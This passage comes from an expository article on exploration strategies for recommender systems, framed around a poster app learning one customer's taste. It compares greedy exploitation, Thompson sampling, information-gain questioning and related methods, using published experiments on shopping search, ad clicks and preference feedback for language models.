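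A constant feature violates this condition. If people tend to like one option more than the other whatever their circumstances, the model needs a feature that always equals 1. For a $u$ that puts a negative weight on that feature and zero on the rest, $x \cdot u$ is always negative, so the matrix is zero. In simulations with two options and 10,000 rounds, Bastani and colleagues found that exploitation did best when the condition held, but that exploitation's regret became linear when they added the constant.

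The poster app has one customer, whose general liking for each style is such a constant. If the customer prefers botanical prints at every hour but the app always predicts a preference for maps, changes in the time of day won't correct the error. The catalogue can provide some variety, because an app that never repeats a poster will eventually run out of maps and have to show other styles, though probably not within fifty rounds.

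The broadest practical evidence for exploitation has the same limit. Bietti, Agarwal and Langford (2018), in *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off*, turned more than 500 labelled datasets into bandit problems. The program sees an example, picks a label and learns only the cost of that label. On 330 datasets that they had not used for choosing settings, they counted statistically significant wins and losses:

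| Exploitation compared with | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|
| Optimistic method (RegCB) | −7 |
| Bootstrapped Thompson sampling, with one member fitted to the unaltered data | +50 |
| Exploitation with occasional random choices | +54 |

Exploitation thus came a close second overall and clearly beat a form of the bootstrap, but the result depends on tuning. When Bietti and colleagues chose the best settings for each method on each dataset, the bootstrap came out ahead of exploitation by 22, possibly because exploitation has fewer settings to adjust. They also report that exploitation may perform poorly on small datasets. More importantly for the poster app, every round of these tests used a new example, so the results support exploitation much more for a model shared across a shop's many customers than for a model of one customer's fixed taste.

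### When many candidates are nearly as good

An app with only two styles does badly if it loses the better one, but an app with fifty styles, ten of which the customer likes about equally, can lose several and still do well. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Algorithms in Multi-Armed Bandit with Many Arms* (Bayati, Hamidi and colleagues, 2020) shows that exploitation does well when the number of options is at least about the square root of the number of rounds and enough of the options are close to the best.

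The proof uses the same kind of random walk as the lock-in calculation, but here getting stuck on one style is useful. Suppose there are ten styles, and the customer likes 90% of the posters in each. For any one style, the chance that its running average always stays above 80% is at least 20%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the ten is at least 89%, so the app will probably settle on a style about as good as these. It drops poor styles quickly, while methods that explore deliberately keep going back to them.

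Trying every style once also has a drawback, so Bayati and colleagues test a version that picks a random subset of the options and exploits within it. This version beat every other method, including Thompson sampling, in their main simulations. For yes-or-no rewards, the best subset size is about $\sqrt{T}$, or seven styles for a session of fifty posters. Another version stays with one style until its average reward drops below a fixed threshold, then moves to a new one.

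How well exploitation works depends heavily on the number of options. In a test with 8,000 rounds, it did well with 300 options and much worse with eight. Bastani and colleagues find instead that additional options make exploitation less likely to succeed, but they define success as finding the right option for every situation, while here a near-best option is enough.

A poster shop can easily meet the condition on numbers. Whether it has enough near-best styles depends on the customer. If the customer loves 30% of styles, seven styles chosen at random have a 92% chance of including at least one of them. For a picky customer who loves 5% of styles, the chance is only 30%, so exploitation within those seven will usually settle on a mediocre style.

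### Short sessions and good starting guesses

The longer lock-in lasts, the more likes the system loses. In the example with maps and botanical prints, the path that begins with one dislike leads to an average loss of about 0.3 likes over ten posters and 1.5 over fifty. Exploration is worthwhile only if it loses fewer likes than that. Jedor and Louëdec (2021), in *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits*, likewise find that the theoretical disadvantage of exploitation is smaller over shorter time spans. Most customers on this path lose nothing, but about one in six loses nearly ten likes over fifty posters.

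Bastani and colleagues give the example of a program that chooses among three dose levels of the blood thinner warfarin. The high dose is right for very few patients. Exploitation never chose the high dose but still made the fewest mistakes over the available patients, because learning who needed that dose would have required too many mistakes. With more patients, the exploring methods would have done better than exploitation. Exploitation would also do badly if mistakes about high-dose patients were more harmful than other mistakes.

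Slivkins and colleagues add that exploration can be unfair, since it burdens the current user and mainly benefits future users. This objection is weaker for a model of one person, because a customer who is shown an odd poster in round five gets better ones from round six, unless the odd poster makes them leave.

A good starting guess protects against bad luck. Suppose the app uses earlier customers' answers to start botanical prints with eight artificial likes and two dislikes, and maps with six and four. One dislike now lowers botanical prints only to 73%, still well above maps. If the customer dislikes every print from the start, maps move ahead after the fourth dislike. The chance of four dislikes in a row is 1 in 625.

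The same guess works against a customer with unusual taste. If most people dislike concert posters, the app starts with an estimate of perhaps 20% that a new customer will like one. A customer who would love them never sees one as long as the estimate for any other style stays above 20%. The results of Maerten and colleagues suggested that other people's answers are of little help in predicting such unusual tastes.

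### Random, optimistic and varied proposals

The simplest fix is to propose a random style in a small share of rounds. With two styles and a 10% share, a customer whom the app would otherwise show only maps sees a botanical print about once every twenty rounds. After the first dislike, botanical prints need two or three likes to catch up with maps, which takes forty to sixty rounds even if the customer likes every one. Customers whom the app already serves well get 0.5 fewer likes per fifty rounds because of random maps. In a short session, random proposals are therefore more useful near the beginning. Over fifty rounds, the $1/t$ schedule mentioned earlier makes about two thirds of its random proposals in the first ten.

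Bietti and colleagues found that random choices made results worse on most datasets, although the hardest datasets may need them. Random choices also make the records reusable. To estimate how another strategy would have performed, an analyst can divide each recorded reward by the probability with which the app made that proposal. An answer to a proposal with a 10% probability counts ten times, because it also represents the nine times the app chose something else. This method has no answers to count for proposals that the app had zero probability of making.

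Bastani and colleagues' Greedy-First method starts by exploiting, and switches to an exploring method if the observations of any option are no longer varied enough. In simulations where the variety condition did not hold, it switched in only 69 or 139 of 1,000 runs, depending on the set-up, and did better than always exploiting or always exploring. But it always switches eventually if some option is worse than the others in every situation. This is normal with one customer of fixed taste, so the method mainly delays exploration.

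Optimistic starting estimates make the app keep trying a style until dislikes pull its estimate below another style's. Suppose each style starts with two artificial likes and no dislikes. After one dislike, botanical prints stand at 67%. The app switches to maps, but the customer likes only 60% of those, so their average will eventually fall below 67% and the app will return to botanical prints. This takes 17 maps on average, a third of a fifty-poster session. Lock-in is still possible, for example if the customer dislikes the first two botanical prints, but the chance of that is 4% instead of 20%.

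Banihashem and colleagues analyse continuing optimism, in the form of a bonus that shrinks as a style collects answers. If the strength of the bonus is fixed, setting it higher makes failure exponentially less likely but never impossible. To remove linear regret, the strength has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Most of the benefit remains even if the app uses the bonus for only a small fraction of its choices. Pessimism gives no protection against failure.

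The bake-off shows that optimism can also make results worse. Bietti and colleagues tried two ways of scoring answers. Scoring a right answer as −1 and a wrong one as 0 in effect starts every untried label as a wrong answer, while scoring a right answer as 0 and a wrong one as 1 starts it as a right one. Exploitation did significantly better with the first, pessimistic scoring on 136 datasets and worse on 42. They warn that pessimistic estimates can still hurt exploitation on some problems, and recommend breaking ties at random so that the program does not always favour the same option.

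A third approach, which Bietti and colleagues call Cover, adds diversity by training several models in sequence. The first fits the data in the ordinary way, and each later one gets a bonus for choosing options that the earlier models rarely choose. The bonus for options that some model already covers shrinks over time. The program then picks among the models' choices. With the best settings for each dataset, the version without purely random choices beat exploitation by 93 datasets. But it also had the most settings to choose from, and a shop cannot tune them for a customer who will answer only fifty times.

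## When should the system ask only in order to learn?

For the customer with one bare wall, the app can choose each proposal purely to learn from the answer. It can do the same in a short quiz for new customers, or at the start of a very long session. In each case, it has to decide which posters to ask about and when to stop asking.

### Three rules for choosing an informative proposal

An ensemble of preference models is enough to apply the usual rules. Let $p_k(x)$ be member $k$'s predicted probability that the person likes poster $x$, and let $\bar p(x)$ be the average over all $K$ members.

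- **Least predictable answer:** show the poster whose average $\bar p(x)$ is closest to 50%.
- **Greatest disagreement:** show the poster on which the members' predictions $p_k(x)$ vary most.
- **Greatest expected information gain:** show the poster whose answer should do most to reveal which member is right.

The expected information gain, in bits, is

$$I(x) = H\big(\bar p(x)\big) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H\big(p_k(x)\big),$$

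where $H$ is the average information in a yes-or-no answer, as defined earlier. As in the earlier calculation for concert posters, subtracting the second term removes the unpredictability that would remain if the app knew which member was right.

Suppose the ensemble divides into two equal halves:

| Poster | One half predicts | Other half predicts | Average | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
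| Map | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Abstract | 51% | 49% | 50% | 0.0003 bits |
| Concert poster | 90% | 10% | 50% | 0.53 bits |
| Film poster | 90% | 60% | 75% | 0.09 bits |

The map, the abstract and the concert poster tie under the least-predictable rule. But all the members predict that the customer is about as likely to like a map as to dislike it, so the app would learn nothing from another answer about a map. The other two rules select the concert poster.

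The least-predictable rule can waste a whole session this way. The app knows from long experience that the customer in the earlier example likes 60% of botanical prints, but it doesn't know whether the customer likes 90% or 10% of concert posters. The rule starts with a concert poster, because a 50% chance of a like is less predictable than a 60% chance. The answer moves the expected chance for concert posters to 82% or 18%. Botanical prints are now less predictable, so the rule picks them in every later round and the app learns nothing more, whereas a second concert poster would have given 0.21 bits of information.

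The disagreement rule avoids this mistake only if it compares probabilities. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) discusses an older method, query by committee. Each member votes yes or no, and the program picks the case with the most evenly split vote. In the table, the vote on the abstract is evenly split, although the members practically agree.

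Disagreement and information gain can still rank posters differently. Predictions of 40% and 60% are as far apart as predictions of 1% and 21%, but the information gain is 0.03 bits for the first pair and 0.09 bits for the second. An answer separates two models better when both predict little noise in it.

The formula also saves a great deal of computation. Calculating the information gain directly means updating the model for each possible answer to each poster, or 20,000 updates for a catalogue of 10,000. Houlsby and colleagues rearrange the calculation so that it needs only the current model's predictions. They compared the rule with eight alternatives on three artificial and eleven real datasets, and it was consistently the best or among the best. The least-predictable rule did badly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy cases. It matched information gain on many of the real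 datasets, probably because they contained little noise, but people's likes and dislikes are noisier.

Choosing questions by information gain occasionally worked poorly for the first few questions, when there was too little data to estimate the model's uncertainty. Houlsby and colleagues suggest picking these early questions at random, but they could make up a large share of a ten-question quiz.

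### Information that doesn't help

An answer can teach the app a lot about the customer without improving its proposals. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) criticizes the information-gain rule because it selects questions for what they reveal about the model's parameters, without considering which predictions the program will have to make. Suppose ten of the shop's 10,000 posters are calligraphy, and calligraphy has its own feature. The app is very unsure of that feature's weight, so the rule may select a question about calligraphy early, although the answer affects only one poster in a thousand.

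The customer's general leniency is another example, since an app meant only to find the best poster doesn't need to know it. Houlsby and colleagues give a version of the formula for such cases. It averages the predictions over the unimportant parameter before calculating how unpredictable they are, so learning about leniency doesn't raise a question's score.

### Testing first and then committing

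The simplest way to learn a customer's preferences while also pleasing them is the test-then-commit scheme from the first section. Suppose a customer likes 60% of maps and 80% of botanical prints. The app shows $n$ of each, then shows only the style with more likes for the remaining $T - 2n$ proposals.

Each map shown during testing loses 0.2 expected likes. If the app then commits to maps by mistake, it loses another 0.2 in each remaining round. The difference between the two observed like rates has a variance of $(0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.4)/n = 0.4/n$. Treating this difference as normally distributed, the expected loss is

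$$0.2\,n + 0.2\,(T-2n)\;\Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.2\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{0.4}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. Here it is the chance of committing to the wrong style.

| Tests of each style | Chance of the wrong choice | Loss over 100 proposals | Loss over 500 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 5.3 likes | 24.5 likes |
| 10 | 16% | 4.5 likes | 17.2 likes |
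| 20 | 8% | 4.9 likes | 11.2 likes |
| 40 | 2% | 8.1 likes | 9.9 likes |

Committing to a style at random would lose 10 likes over 100 proposals and 50 over 500. The normal approximation slightly understates the chance of a wrong choice for small $n$. With ten tests of each style and a coin flip to break ties, the exact chance is 16.5%, while the approximation gives 15.9%.

The best number of tests is about 12 per style for 100 proposals and 33 for 500. The app can't calculate these numbers because they depend on the gap between the two like rates, which is unknown. The earlier rule of thumb, $(T/K)^{2/3}$ tests per style for $T$ proposals and $K$ styles, doesn't require the gap and gives 14 and 40.

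A fixed schedule also does not change as answers arrive. If the customer likes nine of the first ten botanical prints and one of the first ten maps, a plan with $n = 40$ still requires showing thirty more maps.

### Finding one winner

If only the final choice matters, the task is called best-arm (or best-option) identification. The app needs enough evidence that its top option is better than every other option.

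Thompson sampling is poorly suited to this goal because it shows each style only as often as that style is likely to be the best. Russo (2016), in *Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best-Arm Identification*, points out that once one style has a 95% probability of being the best, the method tests the others only about once in twenty rounds. To confirm that botanical prints beat maps, the app needs precise estimates of both. If answers about the two are equally noisy, 100 answers split evenly give as precise a comparison as about 526 answers split 95 to 5.

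Russo's remedy, top-two Thompson sampling, divides the proposals between a leader and a challenger:

1. Draw a model from the posterior and call its favourite the leader.
2. Flip a coin. If it lands heads, show the leader.
3. If it lands tails, keep drawing models until one has a different favourite, and show that challenger.

A bootstrap fit can replace each draw. In the earlier example with seven answers, Thompson sampling proposes styles A, B and C 64%, 25% and 10% of the time. The top-two version proposes them 47%, 37% and 16% of the time, which lowers the expected chance of a like in the current round from 59% to 55%.

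Step 3 takes longer as the app becomes more certain. When the leader has a 95% chance of being the best, it takes about twenty draws on average. It also requires fresh fits, because if every member of a fixed ensemble has the same favourite, the app will never find a challenger.

Russo tested top-two Thompson sampling on five options with success rates from 10% to 50%. Ordinary Thompson sampling needed over 60% more trials than the top-two version to reach 95% confidence, and over 250% more to reach 99%. Testing all five options equally often took more than twice as many trials as the top-two version. When a fair coin decided between the two candidates, the top-two version spent about half its trials on the best option and most of the rest on the runner-up. Russo also proves that the posterior probability of a wrong answer shrinks exponentially under the top-two version but only polynomially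 under ordinary Thompson sampling.

*Top Two Algorithms Revisited* (Jourdan, Degenne and colleagues, 2022) proves guarantees for reaching a chosen level of confidence when answers are bounded, as likes and dislikes are. It also shows that the leader can be the option with the best record so far, which removes the random draw in step 1.

The advantage is smaller in a short session. In Russo's test, ordinary Thompson sampling reached low levels of confidence just as quickly. Distinguishing a 50% like rate from a 40% one with 95% confidence takes about 130 answers about each style, by a normal approximation, so a customer who judges fifty posters won't give enough answers to reach that confidence.

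Confidence about which option is best may also be the wrong goal. If the customer likes two posters almost equally, choosing the wrong one does little harm, so asking many questions to tell them apart would be of little use. Russo's variant, top-two value sampling, therefore ranks options by how much better than the rest they are likely to be, as well as by their chance of being the best.

### When Thompson sampling explores too much

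Thompson sampling has the opposite fault for a customer who wants to enjoy a short session. Russo and colleagues give the example of a gambler who plays a machine with many arms while waiting for friends. If the friends will probably arrive before the gambler has tried every arm, it's better to settle for the best arm found so far.

Suppose the shop has twenty styles, all starting at Beta(1,1), and the customer likes the first poster. That style now has a 67% expected chance of another like, compared with 50% for any other. But Thompson sampling picks it again with a probability of only $2/21$, or about 10%, because at least one of the nineteen untried styles usually gets a higher sampled rate. Even after five likes in a row for that style, when its expected chance is 86%, Thompson sampling picks it again only 24% of the time.

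With five styles instead of twenty, these probabilities rise to 33% and 60%, so an app that expects a short session could limit itself to a few styles. Russo and colleagues also mention satisficing Thompson sampling, which looks for an option close enough to the best and explores only enough to find one.

Another weakness of Thompson sampling is that it never shows a candidate that can't be the best, even if the answer would be very informative. *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling* (Russo and Van Roy, 2014) gives an example that can be adapted to posters. A customer cares about only one of 64 motifs and rates each poster by the share of its motifs that match. The best poster shows only that motif, so Thompson sampling tries single motifs and may need up to 64 attempts. If each poster instead combined half of the remaining motifs, each rating would rule out half of them,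 and six ratings would be enough. The expected rating in the current round is the same either way.

### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy's own method weighs what a proposal loses now against what it teaches. For each way $\pi$ of dividing the next proposal among the candidates, let $\Delta(\pi)$ be the expected regret in this round and $g(\pi)$ the expected information about which candidate is best. Information-directed sampling chooses the division that minimizes

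$$\frac{\Delta(\pi)^2}{g(\pi)}.$$

Information-directed sampling can accept a loss now if the answer is informative enough, but it won't accept one for an answer that doesn't help identify the best candidate. There is always a solution that divides the probability of being proposed between at most two candidates.

Take the customer with botanical prints and concert posters again. At the start, the expected regret is 0.15 for a botanical print and 0.25 for a concert poster, and only the concert poster gives any information. The table shows how often each method proposes a concert poster:

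| Method | At the start | After one like | After one dislike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Information-directed sampling | 100% | 100% | 7% |
| Greatest information gain | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Information-directed sampling tests the concert poster immediately, while the expected loss from a test is small. After a dislike, the expected loss is large, and information-directed sampling makes fewer further tests than Thompson sampling does. The information-gain rule keeps testing regardless of the loss.

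The system deliberately measures information about the best candidate, not about the customer's whole taste. In another of Russo and Van Roy's examples, a shop can display its entire range, and the customer picks their favourite. Displaying everything is always best, so the shop doesn't need to learn the customer's taste. But a method that values all information about taste may remove the favourite to discover the second favourite, then remove that to discover the third.

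An ensemble can estimate $g$ for a single poster if the app groups the members by their favourite candidate:

$$g(x) = H\big(\bar p(x)\big) - \sum_a s_a\, H\big(\bar p_a(x)\big).$$

Here $s_a$ is the share of members whose favourite is $a$, and $\bar p_a(x)$ is their average prediction for poster $x$. In a large catalogue, almost every member may have a different favourite. The formula then gives the same result as ordinary information gain, so grouping members by favourite style would work better.

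Like Thompson sampling, the method chooses the same way regardless of how many rounds remain, because Russo and Van Roy designed it for problems with many rounds. If only one proposal remained, it would still show the concert poster, which has a 50% chance of a like, instead of the botanical print, which has a 60% chance.

The knowledge gradient, an alternative they also discuss, does take into account the number of rounds left. It multiplies that number by the improvement that one answer would bring to the next choice, and adds the result to the candidate's expected reward. An answer about a concert poster raises the expected chance of a like in the next round from 60% to 71%. With one further round to come, the poster scores 0.50 + 0.11 = 0.61 and narrowly beats the botanical print, which agrees with the first section's calculation for two remaining proposals.

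But the knowledge gradient looks only one answer ahead. Suppose the customer likes 50% of items in a familiar style. In a new style, the customer likes either 75% of items, with probability 0.2, or 25%, with probability 0.8. A single like would raise the new style's expected rate to only 46%, which is still below 50%, so no single answer can change the app's choice. The knowledge gradient therefore assigns no value to the information from trying the new style and never tries it, however long the session. Information-directed sampling would sometimes try it, because each answer still gives some information about which style is better.

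### Tests with generated images and robots

To personalize an image generator, the program in *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues, 2026) asks questions only to learn the user's taste. It builds prompts in six steps, starting with a subject and adding details such as style and lighting. At each step, the user sees four images and picks one. The program designs all the questions before the user answers any, choosing prompts whose features should make the estimated weights as precise as possible. With no answers to use yet, it treats each of the four images as equally likely to be picked.

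The users were simulated. In one experiment, each user was a fixed list of weights. In another, the language model GPT-4.1-mini received a description of a style and picked the image that matched it best. Guessing would predict 25% of the model's choices on new questions. After 300 choices, made in 50 rounds of six, the program predicted 60.4% of them, compared with 51.1% when it had asked random questions.

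The benefit varied greatly among the ten styles. Designed questions improved accuracy by 28 percentage points for "cyberpunk" but reduced it by 23 for "forest", 11 for "landscape" and 4 for "noir". If the ten styles are treated as a random sample, the average advantage of 9.4 points has a standard error of about 5.3, so it could be due to chance. The advantage was larger with fewer questions, though even the smallest test used 60 choices. Schacht and colleagues also show images made for one real participant, but report no accuracy figures for that person. They compared their method only with random questions, not with Thompson sampling or questions that adapt to each answer.

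*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) tested information-gain questions with twelve people, who taught a simulated robot to carry a cup of coffee. The robot started with a belief about their preferences from earlier demonstrations, and asked them to choose between pairs of movements. An information-gain rule relies on that starting belief, so if the belief is confidently wrong about a feature, the robot uses its first questions to correct the error. Merker and colleagues therefore made the robot treat poorly demonstrated features as unknown. In simulations, this increased the reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. It also helped significantly in the study with people, but every version there chose its questions by information gain, so the study doesn't show how much that rule contributed.

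The robot learned still more when it told people which feature it was unsure about and asked them to focus on it. People also found these questions easier to answer. But in simulations with one poorly taught feature, the benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined, because answers about a single feature don't show how the person weighs it against the others. A poster app that asked a customer to judge only the colours would learn which colours they like, but not whether they would accept a bad colour to get a good map.

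## What have experiments comparing the strategies found?

Researchers have compared the strategies on a shopping search, on clicks for news and advertisements, and on replies written by language models. Some form of exploration performed best in most of these tests, but sometimes only slightly better than exploitation.

### A shopping search steered by likes and dislikes

The shopping search is the most like the poster app. *Seeker* (Biswas, Pham and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool built at Amazon for shoppers who can picture an item but can't describe it in words. The tool shows a page of items, the shopper can mark any of them as liked or disliked, and the tool then changes the page based on those answers.

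The tool assumes that the shopper has one target item $t$ in mind. It pairs every liked item $i$ with every disliked item $j$ and treats each pair as evidence that the target resembles $i$ more than $j$:

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j \mid t) = \sigma\big(\lVert x_j - x_t\rVert - \lVert x_i - x_t\rVert\big).$$

Here $x$ lists an item's features, and the double bars denote the distance between two lists. If the target were 1 unit closer to the liked item than to the disliked one, the shopper would have answered this way with probability 73%. If it were 1 unit closer to the disliked item, the probability would be 27%. Multiplying these probabilities over all the pairs gives each item in the catalogue a posterior probability of being the target.

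Three likes and three dislikes make nine pairs. The tool counts these as independent answers, although the shopper gave only six, so the posterior is probably overconfident. Biswas and colleagues also found that liked items resembled one another more than disliked items did. They concluded that a like is informative on its own, while a dislike usually needs context. They propose a model that gives likes more weight, but leave testing it to future work.

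The experiment compared four ways of filling a page with twelve items. Exploitation showed the twelve most probable items, and a random strategy showed twelve items chosen at random. A third strategy started with the twelve most probable items and gave each a fixed probability of being replaced by a random item. The fourth, Boltzmann exploration, added random noise to the logarithm of each item's probability and showed the twelve items with the highest totals.

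Boltzmann exploration is closely related to Thompson sampling in this tool. Each possible preference model is a guess about which item is the target, so the best item under that model is the guessed target. Thompson sampling would therefore show each item with a probability equal to its posterior probability of being the target. Boltzmann exploration produces the same proportions if it adds Gumbel noise with scale 1 to the log probabilities. Biswas and colleagues recommend a scale of about 0.35, reduced further for items the shopper has already judged, although they derived it for plain probabilities, not logarithms. If the experiment used that value, an item half as probable as another outranked it 12% of the time, compared with 33% under Thompson sampling. The winning method would then have explored noticeably less than Thompson sampling does.

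Volunteers completed 358 sessions, about 90 for each strategy. The researchers showed each volunteer a target from a catalogue of 2,228 items and asked them to find it within 15 pages by liking and disliking items as if they wanted to buy the target. Those pages hold 180 items, or 8% of the catalogue, so a random search would seldom succeed. After each page, the researchers recorded how high the tool ranked the target, and they scored each session by the best rank the target reached.

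Boltzmann exploration did best by this measure, bringing the target into the top 2% and the top 10% of the catalogue most often and in the fewest pages. Exploitation did about as well with random replacements as without them. Both versions beat random pages when the target had to rank very high, but random pages caught up under looser cutoffs, partly because the measure takes the best of fifteen rankings, so one lucky ranking can be enough.

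With 90 sessions per strategy, a difference of less than about 15 percentage points between two success rates could easily be due to chance. The advantage over exploitation may also come more from variety than from learning. Biswas and colleagues report that the tool sometimes filled a page with nearly identical items, which leaves the shopper little to react to. An app that shows one poster at a time avoids such pages, but it can still show ten similar posters in a row.

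The biggest difference from the poster app is the task. The volunteers looked for an assigned item, so every session had one right answer, which the volunteer knew. A customer choosing posters may be happy with any of several hundred, and may not know their own taste until they see something they like.

### Clicks on advertisements

Older experiments used clicks as rough like-or-dislike answers. A click suggests interest, but a missing click may only mean the person didn't look. Most of these answers also came from different people, so the program learned about visitors in general and used facts about each visitor to adjust its predictions.

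Chapelle and Li compared strategies for choosing among 66,373 advertisements in the same simulated-click test they used to check their approximate posterior. About 500 of the advertisements were eligible for a typical page view. The program updated its model every hour for four days.

| Strategy | Regret |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling, posterior spread halved | 3.72% |
| Thompson sampling | 3.81% |
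| Optimistic bonus (LinUCB), best setting | 4.14% |
| Thompson sampling, posterior spread cut to a quarter | 4.45% |
| Exploitation with 1% random choices | 4.98% |
| Exploitation | 5.00% |
| Random choice | 31.95% |

Exploitation alone achieved 95% of the improvement from random choice to the best strategy. Chapelle and Li suggest that changes in context made the program try different advertisements even when it wasn't exploring on purpose. Bastani and colleagues proved that varied circumstances can protect exploitation in this way, but one customer with a fixed taste provides little of that protection. Adding random choices barely helped because a random advertisement usually did very badly.

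Halving the spread brings a slight gain but also a risk. In a separate simulation with independent options, Chapelle and Li found that a narrower posterior often lowered regret, but some runs went extremely badly. A large advertiser can average over such runs, but in the poster app each one is a customer who leaves without a poster.

### Answers that arrive late

Chapelle and Li also simulated a million rounds on a news site with ten articles, occasionally replacing one. They made the program wait for a batch of answers before learning from any of them.

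| Rounds between updates | Regret of Thompson sampling | Regret of an optimistic method (UCB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,105 | 24,145 |
| 32 | 9,451 | 28,148 |
| 100 | 11,550 | 37,141 |
| 1,000 | 59,256 | 226,220 |

Waiting 32 rounds for answers raised regret by 4% under Thompson sampling and by 17% under the optimistic method. The optimistic method repeats the same choice until it receives new answers, so a bad choice lasts for the whole wait. Thompson sampling draws a new model each round, which varies its choices. This variety is useful for an app that loads several posters at once to avoid pauses. But the percentages may not carry over to such an app, because a batch of ten posters is a fifth of a fifty-poster session, while 32 rounds are a tiny part of a million.

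Chapelle and Li found support for the result in real clicks, using a log of 34 million visits from June 2009 at which Yahoo's front page had shown a randomly chosen news article. They had each strategy choose an article for each visit and counted the visit only if Yahoo had shown the same article. With about twenty articles to choose from, roughly one visit in twenty counted. Thompson sampling was competitive at every update delay tested, and it did significantly better than the other methods when updates came once an hour.

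This way of testing needs no live experiment, but it works only for a small set of candidates. If a shop had shown random posters from a catalogue of 10,000, only about one recorded answer in 10,000 would match the strategy's choice.

### The bootstrap on news and advertisements

Tang, Jiang and colleagues tested bootstrapped Thompson sampling in *Personalized Recommendation via Parameter-Free Contextual Bandits*. They used 2 million Yahoo visits from October 2011, with fewer than fifty articles to choose from, and a million simulated visits with 100 advertisements. The program kept several versions of a logistic model for each article or advertisement. It trained each version on each new answer a random number of times, following the Poisson scheme described earlier. To make a choice, it picked one version at random for each item and showed the item with the highest predicted chance of a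 click.

The table gives each strategy's click rate divided by that of random choice. Each figure is the average of ten runs, and the ranges run from the result with the worst settings to the result with the best. In a cold start the program started with no data, and in a warm start it first trained on 10,000 earlier visits.

| Strategy | News, cold start | News, warm start | Simulated ads, cold start |
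|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, 1 to 30 versions | 1.74–1.80 | 1.70–1.84 | 1.98–1.99 |
| Exploitation | 1.18 | 1.16 | 1.82 |
| Exploitation with 1% to 50% random choices | 1.38–1.77 | 1.38–1.85 | 1.50–1.99 |
| Optimistic bonus (LinUCB) | 1.14–1.63 | 1.16–1.81 | 1.67–1.92 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.77–1.22 | 0.88–1.27 | 0.94–1.57 |
| Thompson sampling, starting guess sets only the spread | 1.22–1.78 | 1.30–1.88 | 1.49–2.01 |

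Exploitation did badly on the news data. Its ten cold-start runs ranged from 0.93 to 1.57, so at least one was worse than choosing at random. All ten warm-start runs fell between 1.155 and 1.161, so the earlier visits made exploitation more consistent but no better. This looks like lock-in, with the same early data leading the program to the same mistake every time. The result also shows that a starting guess based on other people's answers doesn't necessarily keep exploitation from doing badly.

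The bootstrap was best only in the first column, where other methods matched it when well tuned. Its advantage was doing well at every setting. On the news data, changing the share of random choices moved the score between 1.38 and 1.77, and a designer can't know the right share before collecting answers. A designer with one customer who will judge fifty posters has no chance to tune anything, so a method that works untuned is more useful than the average scores suggest.

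With only one version of each model, the program has no ensemble to draw from, but it still scored 1.74 on the news data, close to the 1.80 for five versions. It differed from exploitation only in counting each answer a random number of times, so much of the gain came from this random variation rather than from disagreement among models. Such variation is a less reliable source of exploration, because successive choices depend on the same few random weights. In the warm start, a single version had the lowest average of the four ensemble sizes and the largest variation between runs.

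### Why Thompson sampling did badly in one test and well in another

Ordinary Thompson sampling came close to last in the tests by Tang and colleagues, although Chapelle and Li had found it among the best on the same kind of data. Tang and colleagues attribute the poor result to the starting guess. In the logistic model, $q$ sets both the penalty on the weights and the spread of the random draws. A small $q$ makes the draws so wide that the program chooses almost at random, while a large $q$ narrows the draws but holds the weights near zero, so the program hardly learns.

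Tang and colleagues separated the two effects by dropping the penalty and using $q$ only to set the spread. The best news scores in the cold start then rose from 1.22 to 1.78. They occurred when each weight's starting standard deviation was between 0.03 and 0.1, far below the 1 that a designer might choose by default.

The number of features probably contributed to the difference between the two studies. Chapelle and Li compressed the facts about each visitor into 21 features, while Tang and colleagues used 136. Each feature present adds a random error to the score, so scores vary more from draw to draw when there are more features. Suppose a poster has ten features, each with a starting variance of 1. Its score has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$, so before the first answer, draws within one standard deviation give anything from a 4% to a 96% chance of a like. With a variance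 of 0.1 per feature, the range is 27% to 73%. The designer of a poster app should therefore check what the starting guess implies about whole posters as well as single weights.

A bootstrap with a random starting guess has the same problem. The version that Tang and colleagues tested has no starting guess, so it avoids the problem, but it also lacks the artificial data that protect against a run of unlucky early answers. That protection matters less with 2 million visits than with fifty posters.

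### Choosing which replies to compare

The newest and largest experiments concern language models. Developers often train these models on human feedback. Raters choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, a preference model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write replies that the preference model scores highly. A program can save raters' time by choosing which two replies they compare.

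Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, compared four ways to choose the pair. For each prompt, a small language model wrote 100 replies, and the program selected two:

- passive selection took two at random
- Boltzmann exploration used a single preference model and favoured replies with high scores
- the "infomax" rule used an ensemble of ten preference models and took the pair on which their predictions varied most
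- double Thompson sampling drew two ensemble members and showed the favourite of each, redrawing the second if both had the same favourite

Double Thompson sampling resembles the top-two method, except that the rater sees the leader and the challenger together.

The rater was a much larger model trained on human choices. After each batch of 32 comparisons, the program updated its preference models. To measure progress, the program picked the highest-scoring of 100 replies to each of 2,048 new prompts, and the rater compared those picks with ordinary replies from the same language model.

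Double Thompson sampling produced the best replies. It needed only about 3,000 comparisons to reach the level that passive selection reached after 30,000. Boltzmann exploration worked best at settings close to pure exploitation and still fell well short, so the improvement came from using the ensemble's uncertainty and not merely from showing better replies. Infomax did very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept selecting replies that were informative for the preference models but had no chance of being the best.

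One prompt shows how the mistakes arose. The simulated rater preferred reply A to reply B 57.5% of the time, but both methods at some point predicted a preference for B. Under double Thompson sampling, the ensemble's range of predictions still included a preference for A, so the program kept exploring and had corrected the prediction after 40,000 comparisons. Boltzmann exploration used a single model, which had no such range, and still predicted a preference for B.

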